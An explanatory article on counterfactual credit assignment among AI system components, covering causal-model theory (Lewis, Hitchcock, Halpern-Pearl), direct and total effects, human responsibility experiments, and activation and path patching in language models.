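# Counterfactual credit assignment among interdependent components of AI systems

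## What does it mean to give credit to one part of an AI system?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each part of a system contributed to what the whole system did. Counterfactual credit assignment compares the actual outcome with the one that would have followed if a part had been absent or had behaved differently. David Hume defined a cause in roughly these terms in 1748, and David Lewis built a full theory of causation on the idea in 1973, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) recounts. On Lewis's view, a cause is something that makes a difference compared with what would have happened without it.

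Giving credit to one part of an AI system means attributing a share of an outcome, good or bad, to that part. Credit is causal and implies no praise or blame, so a faulty part can receive most of the credit for a wrong answer.

### Components

A component is any part of a system that can receive credit. It may be as small as a neuron (a single number in a network's internal state) or an attention head (a unit that carries information between positions in a text). Attention heads are part of transformers, the design behind most current language models. A component may also be a module, a whole model, or an agent that acts alongside others.

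Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, treat a trained model as a computation graph, a web of simple functions that pass their results forward, and call each function with its own parameters a component. The researcher chooses how to divide the model, so the same transformer can be split into attention blocks, single heads or single parameters. In the paper's experiments, a small image classifier had 2,306 components, each a filter that scans the picture for some pattern, and a larger vision model had 82,944, each a row of a weight matrix. *AtP* (2024), which presents a fast method for tracing a language model's behaviour to its parts, uses the same kind of graph, in which a whole layer can count as one node. Researchers have not agreed on the right size for a component. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest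 for the Right Mediator*, survey the options, including directions in a network's internal space that match no single neuron, and find that each has drawbacks.

We can also divide an AI system into even larger components. If a product contains a search tool, a model that drafts text and a second model that checks the draft, we can treat each as a single component, regardless of what happens inside it.

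*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes giving credit to components from giving it to parts of the input or to training examples.

### What the credit is for

The most practical use of credit assignment is debugging. Shah and colleagues scored every component of an image classifier for its effect on a given prediction, then used the scores to decide which components to switch off. This let them correct individual errors, make a classifier "forget" a whole class of images, and locate a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted during training that makes the model misbehave. Credit assignment is also needed in training when several agents learn from one shared reward, because the learning rule requires an estimate of which agents' actions produced it.

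Other people want to explain why a system behaved as it did. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request. Its refusal may have come from an internal representation of toxicity, or merely from the mention of a demographic group. We would expect the model to behave sensibly on new requests only in the first case.

Assigning credit also matters for accountability. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis over many steps, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the assistant at step 10 and given drugs to raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have had an estimated 82% chance of success. A reviewer of the case will want to know that estimate,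 and also how much of the effect depends on the later actions of the clinician and the assistant.

### Why correlation does not settle it

A simple way to look for the responsible component is to find one whose activity correlates with the outcome. Much early work on language models did this with probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal activations to see whether they can read off some property, such as whether a sentence is true. A good probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether anything later in the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, treats this as a standing limitation of the method.

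Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show the gap between what a probe can decode and what affects a model's answer, using a small vision model that counts black shapes on a grid. The model keeps a separate vector for each patch of the image and updates it layer by layer. In the last layers, a probe on the patches that contain shapes recovers the count with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing such a vector with its counterpart from an image with a different count did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but transplanting the vector of a single shape from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the same shape appears in both images. The study used only one model and toy images, but the mismatch held across the 20 pairs of images they tried.

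Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for a language model in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They studied a probe that detects truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an openly available model, while the model was instructed to answer falsely. They split the model's activations into thousands of features and ranked them in two ways, by how strongly the probe's weights point along them and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Deleting the shared features flipped the answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. On statements held back from the ranking, deleting the shared features flipped 12% and deleting the probe-only features flipped 8.5%, so the ordering is firmer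 than the size of the gap.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, restate a textbook point that when A correlates with B, A may cause B, but something else may just as well cause both. For example, activations in one layer may predict refusal perfectly because an earlier layer drives both the activations and the refusal. They sort questions on a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers whether A correlates with B, the middle rung whether changing A changes B, and the top rung whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input. Evidence from a lower rung does not answer a question on a higher one, and credit for a particular outcome is a question on the top rung.

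### Causal models and interventions

To answer such questions one needs an explicit account of what depends on what. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each of which gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes:

V = f(direct causes of V)

The equation runs one way, from the causes on the right to the effect on the left. A diagram can show the model with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A few variables have no causes inside the model and take their values from outside it.

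The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level is the knob setting (0 to 3) if the gas is connected, and 0 otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter. If the meat is on the grill, it cooks to the level of the flame. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, the meat comes out well done.

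An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations as they are. The usual notation is

do(Flame = 1)

If somebody pours kerosene into the grill and lights it, the flame is low regardless of the gas level. The equation for the meat still holds, so the meat comes out rare. The gas level stays at 3 because changes travel only in the direction of the arrows.

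Neural networks suit this treatment unusually well. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, point out that a network already is a structural causal model, with the input as the outside variables and the activations as the inner ones. Unlike an epidemiologist, who has to guess at the equations, the researcher knows every one of them exactly and can intervene as often as she likes, though most of the variables have no obvious meaning. Agents that act partly by chance are harder to analyse. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that several causal models can fit the same observed behaviour and still give different answers about what would have happened, so they have to add assumptions before they can compute a counterfactual.

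Running a system "without" a component always means running it with something else in place of that component's output. Researchers commonly test a component by ablation, which means overwriting its contribution with zero, an average or a sample from elsewhere. Shah and colleagues stress that this does not remove the component. The substitute is often a value that the rest of the network would never normally receive.

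### Total and direct effect

Suppose, then, that we intervene on a component Z and set it to a new value z′. The total effect is the change in the outcome Y when every other component responds as its equation dictates:

total effect = Y under do(Z = z′) − actual Y

The direct effect is the change in Y when the components that lie between Z and the outcome, M for short, keep the values m that they actually had:

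direct effect = Y under do(Z = z′, M = m) − actual Y

In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which dates from 2001, Pearl (2013) illustrates the difference between total and direct effects with a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. Pregnancy also raises the risk of thrombosis, and the pill prevents pregnancies. Its total effect therefore combines a possible harm with a protection that depends on how likely the women were to become pregnant. The direct effect is only what the pill itself does to the blood. Which effect is relevant depends on the question. A court hearing a discrimination case needs the direct effect of an applicant's sex on hiring, with qualifications held equal, while a health service deciding whether to offer a drug to people who will go on living as they do needs the total effect.

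A component's direct effect can depend a good deal on the values at which we hold the intermediate variables. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if we hold the aspirin at what the patient takes when untreated, which is none, but it works if we hold the aspirin at a full dose. The formula above uses the values from the actual run.

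Researchers have used this vocabulary on language models at least since *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which examined how much of a model's gender bias flows through particular neurons and attention heads. Ablating a component and letting the network run measures the component's total effect. Measuring only what the component itself adds to the final output approximates its direct effect, but a ranking based on this measure omits any component that works entirely by changing what a later component computes. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports this limitation in its own scores.

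### A retriever, a writer and a checker

A small example will make the difficulty plain. A question-answering system has a retriever R, which looks up a document, a writer W, which drafts an answer from it, and a checker C, which reads the draft and repairs it if it is wrong. Let R = 1 if the retriever finds the right document, W = 1 if the draft is correct, C = 1 if the checker steps in with a correct answer of its own, and Y = 1 if the user ends up with a correct answer. The equations are

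W = R

C = 1 − W

Y = max(W, C)

One arrow runs from the retriever to the writer. Two leave the writer, one straight to the output and one to the checker, and a last arrow runs from the checker to the output. In the run that concerns us the retriever did its job, so R = 1, W = 1, C = 0 and Y = 1. (Philosophers will recognise two children throwing rocks at a bottle, where the second rock would have broken it had the first one missed.)

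Correlation doesn't help assign credit here. If the system runs a thousand times on a mix of good and bad documents, Y is 1 every time, because either the draft is right or the checker repairs it. The quality of the draft therefore has no correlation with the outcome, even though the user reads the writer's draft whenever the document is good.

So what would have happened without the writer's correct draft? Set W to 0 and there are two ways to go on.

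| | R | W | C | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong draft, checker responds | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong draft, checker stays idle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the checker follows its equation, it detects and repairs the bad draft, and Y stays at 1, so the writer's total effect is 1 − 1 = 0. If we instead hold the checker idle, as it actually was, Y falls to 0, and the writer's direct effect is 0 − 1 = −1. This second supposition overrides both the writer's equation and the checker's. Philosophers call it a non-foretracking counterfactual because it changes a cause while holding one of its effects fixed.

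Both calculations are right. An engineer who wants to know whether the product would still work with a bad writer should use the first, and someone who wants to know where this particular answer came from will probably prefer the second. Using a single number for "the writer's contribution" causes problems, because by one method the writer contributed nothing and by the other the whole result depended on it.

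Real networks also behave this way, though less neatly. McGrath and colleagues ablated layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model while it completed factual statements. They expected the total effect of losing a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, since damage ought to spread. For most layers it was smaller, because later parts of the network compensated for the loss, restoring roughly 70% of it in the middle layers. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the layer that produced the original output in the intact network is responsible for it, or the layers that would have compensated. The sepsis case raises the same problem. An override at step 10 would have changed the later decisions of both the clinician and the assistant, and an analyst can either let those decisions change or hold them to what they were.

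When components depend on one another, one component's contribution is not fixed until someone specifies what the others are assumed to do.

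## What is a non-foretracking counterfactual?

If we suppose that the writer's draft had been wrong, we still have to decide what else about the run would have been different. Philosophers distinguish three readings. On a backtracking reading, whatever caused the draft would also have been different. On a foretracking reading, everything the draft affected would have been different. On a non-foretracking reading, some of the things the draft affected would have been different, while others would have stayed the same. These readings give different answers about the same system.

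### Backtracking and foretracking

In the earlier run, the retriever found the right document, the writer drafted a correct answer and the checker stayed idle. Someone might reason that if the draft had been wrong, the retriever must have failed, since the writer in this system errs only when it has the wrong document. This is a backtracking counterfactual, and it is a sound way to diagnose a fault, because an engineer who sees a bad draft has good reason to suspect the retriever. But it doesn't work as a basis for credit, because it makes the retriever's success depend on a draft that came after it.

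Lewis kept backtracking out of his theory of causation for this reason. On his standard reading, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we keep the past as it was until just before the change, let a small "miracle" cause the change, and then let events follow the usual laws. Suppose Gretta cracks an egg at 8.00, fries it and eats it. If she had not cracked it, she would not have eaten an egg. We could imagine that the egg got into the pan anyway, but then the shell in the bin, the traces of egg on her fingers and her memory of cracking it would each need its own miracle. Lewis counts a world with so many miracles as further from ours than one where she eats no egg.

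On Lewis's reading, therefore, changes spread forwards but not backwards. The same is true of an intervention in a structural causal model. Under do(W = 0), R stays at 1 and the checker responds.

Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, pointed out that these rules govern only what we may tacitly hold fixed. We can still hold an effect fixed explicitly, with a supposition of the form "If c had not occurred, but e had occurred anyway, then...", where c in fact causes e. Hitchcock calls this an "explicitly nonforetracking" counterfactual. An example is "if the draft had been wrong, but the checker had stayed idle anyway, the user would have received a wrong answer". In the notation of interventions, this uses do(W = 0, C = 0) instead of do(W = 0). The supposition holds fixed only the effects that the speaker names. The user's answer is also an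 effect of the draft, but it must remain free to change or we would learn nothing from the counterfactual.

### Preemption

Hitchcock needed such counterfactuals for cases of preemption, in which the actual cause prevents a backup from producing the same outcome. In the best-known case, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle was. Nearly everyone judges that Suzy broke the bottle. Yet if she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later, so the shattering does not depend on her throw.

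Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, writes the case with a variable for each throw (ST and BT), one for each rock's hitting the intact bottle (SH and BH), and one for the shattering (BS):

SH = ST

BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, and otherwise 0

BS = max(SH, BH)

In fact both children throw, so SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. If we set ST to 0 and let the other variables change in response, BH becomes 1 and the bottle still breaks. If we set ST to 0 but hold BH at its actual value of 0, the bottle survives. Billy's throw fails the same test, because without it the bottle breaks whichever other variables we hold at their actual values. So only the non-foretracking counterfactual distinguishes between the children.

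Lewis had another remedy, which was to count as a cause anything joined to the outcome by a chain of dependence. Hitchcock tests it on a trainee assassin who shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to fire if the trainee loses his nerve. The death does not depend on the trainee's shot. But the bullet in flight depends on the shot, and the death depends on the bullet, because the supervisor has already held her fire by the time the bullet is in the air. Hitchcock objects that this makes us imagine a bullet vanishing in mid-air to reach a verdict that seems obvious without it. It is much simpler to say that if the trainee had not shot, and the supervisor had not either, the victim would have lived. The case of the two rocks has no such chain, because Billy's rock is on its way throughout.

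The assassin example has the same equations as our writer and checker example. If T stands for the trainee's shot, S for the supervisor's shot and V for the victim's death, then S = 1 − T and V = max(T, S).

### Active routes

Hitchcock uses this to define causation. A route from X to Z is a series of arrows leading from X to Z, and an intermediate variable is any variable on some route between them. Hitchcock tests a route by setting every intermediate variable that is *not* on it to its actual value, leaving the other equations unchanged, and checking whether some change in X would change Z. If so, the route is active. One event is a cause of another if an active route joins them in an appropriate model.

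The writer's draft could affect the user's answer directly or through the checker. To test the direct route, we hold the checker idle. A wrong draft then produces a wrong answer, so the direct route is active. For the route through the checker, there is no intermediate variable outside the route to hold fixed, so we test whether the answer depends on the draft when everything responds. It doesn't, so that route is inactive. The draft was therefore a cause of the correct answer by the direct route.

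The retriever takes a little more care, because there are two components that we might hold fixed.

| | R | W | C | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever fails, everything responds | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Retriever fails, checker stays idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retriever fails, writer is right anyway | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the checker idle, the answer depends on the retriever, and the route from retriever to writer to answer is active. In the last row, we suppose that the retriever fails but the writer's draft is correct anyway, perhaps because the writer learned the answer in training. The checker still follows its equation but has nothing to repair, so the user gets a correct answer. This shows that the retriever can affect the answer only through the draft. It doesn't measure the retriever's credit, because if it did, a retriever could never get any, however much the writer relied on it.

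*Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation* (Yablo, 2000), a set of draft notes with a similar proposal, gives a rule against this mistake. In its example, Hit's bowling ball knocks Miss's ball aside and topples a pin. If we hold fixed that Miss's ball never arrives, the toppling depends on Hit's throw, as it should. But if we instead hold fixed that Hit's ball arrives, the pin falls whatever anyone did earlier, so no throw counts as a cause. Yablo's rule is that the facts we hold fixed must allow at least one candidate to count as a cause. Holding fixed that the draft is correct breaks this rule, since the answer is then correct whatever the other components do.

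The definition also gives a sensible result when the retriever actually fails. In that run R = 0, W = 0, C = 1 and Y = 1, so the draft is wrong and the checker repairs it. On Lewis's definition, the wrong draft caused the right answer, because the draft set off the checker and the checker supplied the answer, and such a chain of dependence is enough. On Hitchcock's test there is no active route, because the answer is right whatever the draft, whether the checker is held at 1 or nothing is held fixed. Hitchcock applies the test to an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck and ducking saved him, but few people would credit the boulder with his survival. Likewise, the writer gets no credit for the right answer when its contribution was a mistake that prompted the checker's repair.

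An *appropriate* model is harder to define. Hitchcock requires that its equations imply no false counterfactuals and that its variables stand for distinct events. He also excludes possibilities too remote to take seriously. If we add a variable for the boulder's being one metre from the hiker's head, hold it at 1, and suppose that the boulder never fell, the hiker has no warning, does not duck and dies. The route through his ducking then becomes active, and the boulder counts as having saved his life. This result requires a boulder that appears from nowhere, so Hitchcock leaves the variable out as too far-fetched, and he admits that the choice is pragmatic. Our example avoids this problem because an idle checker is an ordinary failure, but in other systems the verdict can depend on what the modeller finds believable. If two components each need the other's output, the stipulated state may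 be impossible.

### Fixing an effect and fixing something independent

The common phrase "holding the other components fixed" covers two different things. Suppose the question-answering system also has a module that picks the page layout and receives no information about the draft. When we imagine a wrong draft, the layout module does what it did before, and so does the retriever, which comes before the writer. Adding "and the layout stayed the same" to the supposition changes nothing, because the equations already imply it. Any counterfactual holds such components fixed.

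"And the checker stayed idle" stipulates something about an effect of the changed component, so it needs a justification that the layout module does not. Given a wrong draft, the checker's equation sets C to 1, and we override it.

We can state the test generally. Let Z be the component we change, z′ its new value, and K another component whose actual value was k. If no route leads from Z to K, then K still equals k under do(Z = z′), and

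do(Z = z′, K = k) gives the same result as do(Z = z′)

Only a component downstream of the change can make the two differ. Even a downstream component may not, since a checker too crude to detect this particular error would have stayed idle anyway. Whether a calculation involves a stipulation therefore depends on the causal arrows, not the wording. In Billy's case, holding fixed that he threw involves no stipulation, because Suzy's throw did not affect that. But his rock missed the bottle only because of her throw, so holding the miss fixed overrules an effect of the throw and is a stipulation.

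### Controlled and natural direct effects

Pearl's two kinds of direct effect, also from 2001, are non-foretracking quantities as well, and they differ in the value at which we hold the intermediate variables. For the controlled direct effect, the analyst picks a value m for the intermediate variable M and keeps it there on both sides of the comparison:

CDE(m) = E[Y under do(Z = z′, M = m)] − E[Y under do(Z = z, M = m)]

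Here E stands for the average over runs, or over people in a medical study. For the natural direct effect, M takes the value that it would have had in each run before the change. If M(z) is the value of M when Z = z, then

NDE = E[Y under do(Z = z′, M = M(z))] − E[Y under do(Z = z)]

In Pearl's example, we get a controlled direct effect of the drug by holding the patient's aspirin at a full dose, and the natural direct effect by holding it at whatever dose she would take without the drug.

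For the writer, let z be a correct draft and z′ a wrong one. If the checker is held idle, the controlled direct effect of changing z to z′ is 0 − 1 = −1. If the checker is forced to step in, the effect is 1 − 1 = 0, because the user gets a correct answer either way. The natural direct effect is −1, because a correct draft leaves the checker idle. In a single run that follows fixed equations, with z as the actual value, calculating the natural direct effect is the same as applying Hitchcock's test of the direct route with z′ as the alternative value.

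It is tempting to treat the direct effect as one slice of the total, with the effect through the checker as the other slice. The natural indirect effect keeps Z at z and moves M to the value it would take under z′:

NIE = E[Y under do(Z = z, M = M(z′))] − E[Y under do(Z = z)]

For our writer this is 1 − 1 = 0, because a checker that steps in when the draft is already correct changes nothing. The direct effect is −1, the indirect effect 0 and the total effect 0, so the slices do not add up. Pearl's actual identity subtracts the indirect effect of the *reverse* change:

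total effect (z to z′) = NDE (z to z′) − NIE (z′ to z)

If the draft is wrong and the checker is made idle again, the user loses the correct answer, which gives −1. The total is then −1 − (−1) = 0. The checker's repair matters only when the draft is wrong, and a sum that leaves out this interaction will give the wrong contribution for each path.

### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

Direct effects measure size, but Halpern and Pearl wanted a definition of when one event was an actual cause of another. Each version of their definition requires that both events happened, that changing the first would have prevented the second under some permitted contingency (an assumption about the other variables), and that the cause contains no superfluous parts. The versions differ in which contingencies they permit.

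The 2005 definition lets a contingency give other variables values they did not actually have, with a safeguard. Once we restore the cause, the outcome must still occur, whichever of the contingency's changes we keep and whichever of the remaining variables we return to their actual values. Halpern (2008) recounts in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that the first version, from 2001, had a weaker safeguard that proved too liberal. In the example that exposed the problem, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C kills the prisoner. The 2001 definition counted A's loading as a cause, using a contingency in which B shoots and C doesn't. The 2005 safeguard rules this out because, if we keep only the change to C, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun.

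Halpern's 2015 definition drops both the freedom and the safeguard. A contingency may only freeze variables at their actual values. Under the 2005 definition, we can show that Suzy broke the bottle by supposing that Billy never threw. That changes a second, independent fact, so it isn't a non-foretracking counterfactual. Under the 2015 definition, we have to let Billy throw and hold fixed the fact that his rock missed. Since freezing an independent variable at its actual value makes no difference, a single component counts as a cause under this definition if and only if the outcome depends on it when everything responds or when some of its effects are frozen.

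The definitions agree about Suzy, and about our writer. They part company elsewhere.

| Is it a cause? | Hitchcock, active route | Halpern and Pearl, 2005 | Halpern, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw | yes | yes | yes |
| Lightning, when a dropped match would also have burned the forest | no | yes | only together with the match |
| An antidote in coffee that nobody poisoned | no | yes | only together with the absence of poison |
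| One source that feeds two components, either of which suffices | no | yes | yes |

The forest fire is a case of overdetermination, in which both causes operate and either would have been enough. Neither cause preempted the other, so there is no inactive backup to hold fixed, and holding variables at their actual values cannot show that the fire depends on either cause. Hitchcock offers a looser test for such cases, though he finds it less well motivated. It lets variables off the causal route take non-actual values as long as the variables on the route keep their actual values. The antidote case shows the problem with allowing too much freedom in choosing non-actual values. Under the 2005 definition, a bodyguard counts as having saved someone who was never in danger, because the victim would have needed the antidote if there had been poison.

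The last row of the table is a warning for anyone who tests components one path at a time. Imagine a retriever that feeds two writers, either of whom can produce the answer alone. If the retriever fails, both writers fail and the user gets nothing, so the retriever is plainly a cause. But when we test the route through the first writer we hold the second at its actual, correct output, and the answer survives. The same happens the other way round. Neither route is active, and a component on which everything depended ends up with no credit. Halpern's 2015 definition avoids this because it also permits freezing nothing. It has a cost in computation, though. To decide whether a single variable is a cause under it is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case, and a large system has an enormous number of sets of variables that one might freeze. (The 2005 definition is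 harder still.)

All the Halpern-Pearl versions have trouble with one further case. The bodyguard again puts an antidote in the coffee, and this time an assassin adds poison, but only *because* the antidote is there, to make the bodyguard look good. If the poison is held fixed and the antidote is removed, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival. Most people would say that the bodyguard merely neutralised a danger that he had set off himself. Halpern therefore ranks situations by how normal they are and discards contingencies less normal than what actually happened. This excludes the contingency in which the coffee contains poison but no antidote, since the assassin adds poison only when the antidote is there. The ranking formalises Hitchcock's exclusion of far-fetched possibilities, and it needs the same kind of judgement from whoever builds the model. Separate measures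 of degree describe how *much* each cause contributed.

### Looking back and looking ahead

There is a good case for using foretracking counterfactuals when we decide what to do and non-foretracking ones when we judge what has been done. Suppose that a company wants to replace the writer with a cheaper model that makes more mistakes. The company needs to know what users will receive, and the checker will go on repairing drafts. A non-foretracking calculation, which holds the checker idle, overstates the damage because it describes a situation that the company will not be in. If the company also plans to switch off the checker, it should compute do(W = 0, C = 0), but then the checker is idle because of the plan, not because the calculation stipulates it.

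When we look back at a finished run, the checker's readiness to act seems much less relevant, because it did nothing and the user read the writer's words. If we let the checker respond in the counterfactual, then adding a checker that stays idle during the run reduces the writer's credit from full to zero, even though the answer was produced in the same way. The same reasoning would let the trainee assassin escape blame by pleading that he made no difference, since his supervisor would have fired.

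Hitchcock allows that our causal judgements sometimes depend on a single active route and sometimes on the net effect along all routes. Experiments with people suggest that the net effect considerably influences their judgements, even when they are assigning responsibility for something that has already happened.

Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, asked participants to imagine a village where building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. They saw which three people had helped build a ship and how many others in each trade the village had, then rated from 0 to 100 how responsible each helper was for the success. The three helpers always played an equal part, and the ship always got built. Other participants saw the same setup with gears of three colours in a machine instead of villagers.

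Wu and Gerstenberg predicted that a helper would get less responsibility the easier it would have been to replace him. If replacement i would have agreed to help with probability pᵢ, the chance of finding at least one is

replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is a foretracking calculation, in which we imagine that the carpenter had said no and let the other carpenters respond. The blacksmith and the tailor still help, but we don't need to stipulate this, because their choices never depended on the carpenter's. If we instead held the other carpenters idle, as they actually were, the ship would have failed without this carpenter no matter how many others lived in the village, and every helper would deserve the same rating.

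People held helpers less responsible when they were easier to replace. In the first experiment, with 100 participants and up to three replacements per helper, responsibility ratings fell as the number of replacements rose, and the first replacement made the largest difference. The average ratings correlated with the model's predictions at 0.99 for craftspeople and 0.96 for gears. The second experiment, with another 100 participants, also varied how busy the replacements were (or how brittle, for gears), to check that people were not simply counting replacements. A craftsperson whose four replacements were all likely to be free got an average rating of 63.3, compared with 69.5 when all four were likely to be busy. The effect of replacements appeared again in a third experiment, with 100 students, which varied how available the helper had been. Helpers who had been likely to be available tended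 to get higher ratings, most noticeably among gears, but for craftspeople the results were also consistent with no effect.

Wu and Gerstenberg's *Corrigendum to ‘If not me, then who?’* corrects one detail of the method. They had put the first 50 participants in one condition (people or gears) and the next 50 in the other, instead of assigning them at random. This weakens any comparison between people and gears, but it doesn't undermine the effect of replacements, which comes from comparing ratings by the same participants.

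These results count against the claim that people look back only with non-foretracking counterfactuals, but they don't show that people use only foretracking ones. By the model's estimate, a craftsperson who was not busy would have been free 75% of the time, so with four such replacements the chance of failing to find one was 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. If responsibility were just the difference the helper made, his rating should have been close to zero, but it was 63. In the fitted model for that experiment, going from irreplaceable to fully replaceable lowers a craftsperson's rating by only 13 points, from about 77 to 64. The drop was larger in the first experiment, at about 28 points. In each of the first two experiments, a model that ignores replacements was the best fit for about a third of the participants, some of whom explained that every trade was needed, so each helper had an equal share.

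Participants may also have taken "responsible" to refer partly to how important a person was before anyone acted. Wu and Gerstenberg describe earlier research that distinguishes this importance from how close the person's action came to deciding the outcome, judged after the fact. A village with only one tailor has good reason to value that tailor before any ship is built, and this may have affected participants' ratings.

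Experiments with colliding balls also support a mixed account. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) describes a scene in which ball A strikes a stationary ball B, which knocks ball E through a gate. Participants thought E would have gone through even without B, but they still gave B fairly high responsibility, though less than A. Gerstenberg concludes that people care about both *whether* a cause made a difference and *how* the outcome came about. His model tests for the *how* by slightly shifting a ball's starting position and checking whether the fine details of the outcome change.

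More recent evidence makes it even harder to justify holding other people's actions fixed. *Responsibility for influencing others* (Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants assigned more responsibility to people who could influence other group members, and still more to those who knew they might have this influence. A calculation that holds the others' actions fixed leaves this influence out, because it consists of changes in those actions.

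## What does holding other components fixed show inside a single neural network?

We can rerun a neural network to see how the other components respond when one changes, whereas in a group we could only guess what the others would have done if one member had acted differently. A researcher can change one component and let the rest respond, then repeat the run with the rest held at the values they had in the original run. The component's measured contribution is often quite different between the two runs.

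### A running sum

A transformer represents each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Neither overwrites the list. Both add their outputs to it, so what reaches the end is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream:

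final sum = starting values + outputs of all the heads + outputs of all the MLPs

The network divides this sum by a normalisation factor, which grows with the sum's overall size, and converts the result into a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the token.

An attention head calculates an attention pattern, a set of weights on the positions in the text, and uses the weights to mix information from those positions into the current one. A head that puts a large weight on a token "attends to" it.

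A head can therefore affect the answer by two routes. Its output goes straight into the final sum, and later heads and MLPs also read that output and may change what they add. The straight contribution is easy to calculate, because the conversion to logits is linear once we fix the normalisation factor:

head's contribution to a token's logit = (head's output · token's direction) / normalisation factor

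The direction is the pattern of numbers that raises that token's score. McGrath and colleagues show that if we replace the head's output and hold every later component at its actual value, the change in this quantity is the head's direct effect.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another input. If everything after the component responds freely, the method measures a total effect.

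In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used this method, along with several others, to work out how the language model GPT-2 small (released in 2019, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each) finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. They measured the outcome as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which is positive when the model gives the right name a higher probability. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences.

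We can find the total effect of a head A on this outcome in four steps:

1. Run the model on a second sentence, with the same grammar but three unrelated names, and store A's output.
2. Run the model on the original sentence and note the logit difference.
3. Run it on the original sentence again, but overwrite A's output with the stored one. Every later head, MLP and normalisation step computes as usual from what it now receives.
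4. Read off the new logit difference and subtract the old one.

If a′ is the stored output, then

total effect of A = logit difference under do(A = a′) − actual logit difference

The second sentence supplies an output that keeps the grammar but loses the information about who should get the drink.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate a head's direct effect from its effect through other heads. The method measures A's influence at a chosen point in the network, called the receiver. To measure A's direct effect on the answer, we use the final sum as the receiver.

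1. Run the model on both sentences. Store every head's output on the original sentence and A's output on the second.
2. Run the original sentence with A set to its output from the second sentence and every other head restored to its stored output from the original. The MLPs and the normalisation steps compute afresh.
3. Save the value that arrives at the receiver.
4. Run the original sentence once more and change only the receiver, which gets the saved value. Let everything after it respond, and read off the logit difference.

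direct effect of A = logit difference under do(A = a′, other heads = their actual outputs) − actual logit difference

Restoring the heads after A is what makes this a non-foretracking counterfactual, since some of them would have responded to the change.

Suppose component A contributes 2.0 to the logit difference, and a later MLP subtracts 0.5 whenever A's output is present. A later head, B, contributes 0.5 when A's output is present and 1.2 when it is missing. Everything else adds 1.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the normalisation factor stays the same.

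| | A | MLP | B | Rest | Logit difference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual run | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | |
| A patched, everything responds | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 | −0.8 |
| A patched, other heads held fixed | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| A patched, everything else held fixed | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −2.0 |

The total effect is −0.8. The direct effect depends on which components we hold fixed, so two papers can both report a head's direct effect and mean different quantities. Path patching gives −1.5 because it treats an MLP as part of the path from one head to the next and lets it respond. The contribution formula also holds the MLP fixed and gives −2.0.

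Unlike in the system with the writer and checker, the direct and indirect effects here add up to the total, because the last step in a running sum is addition. A's own loss of 2.0 is offset by 0.5 from the MLP and 0.7 from B, leaving a total loss of 0.8.

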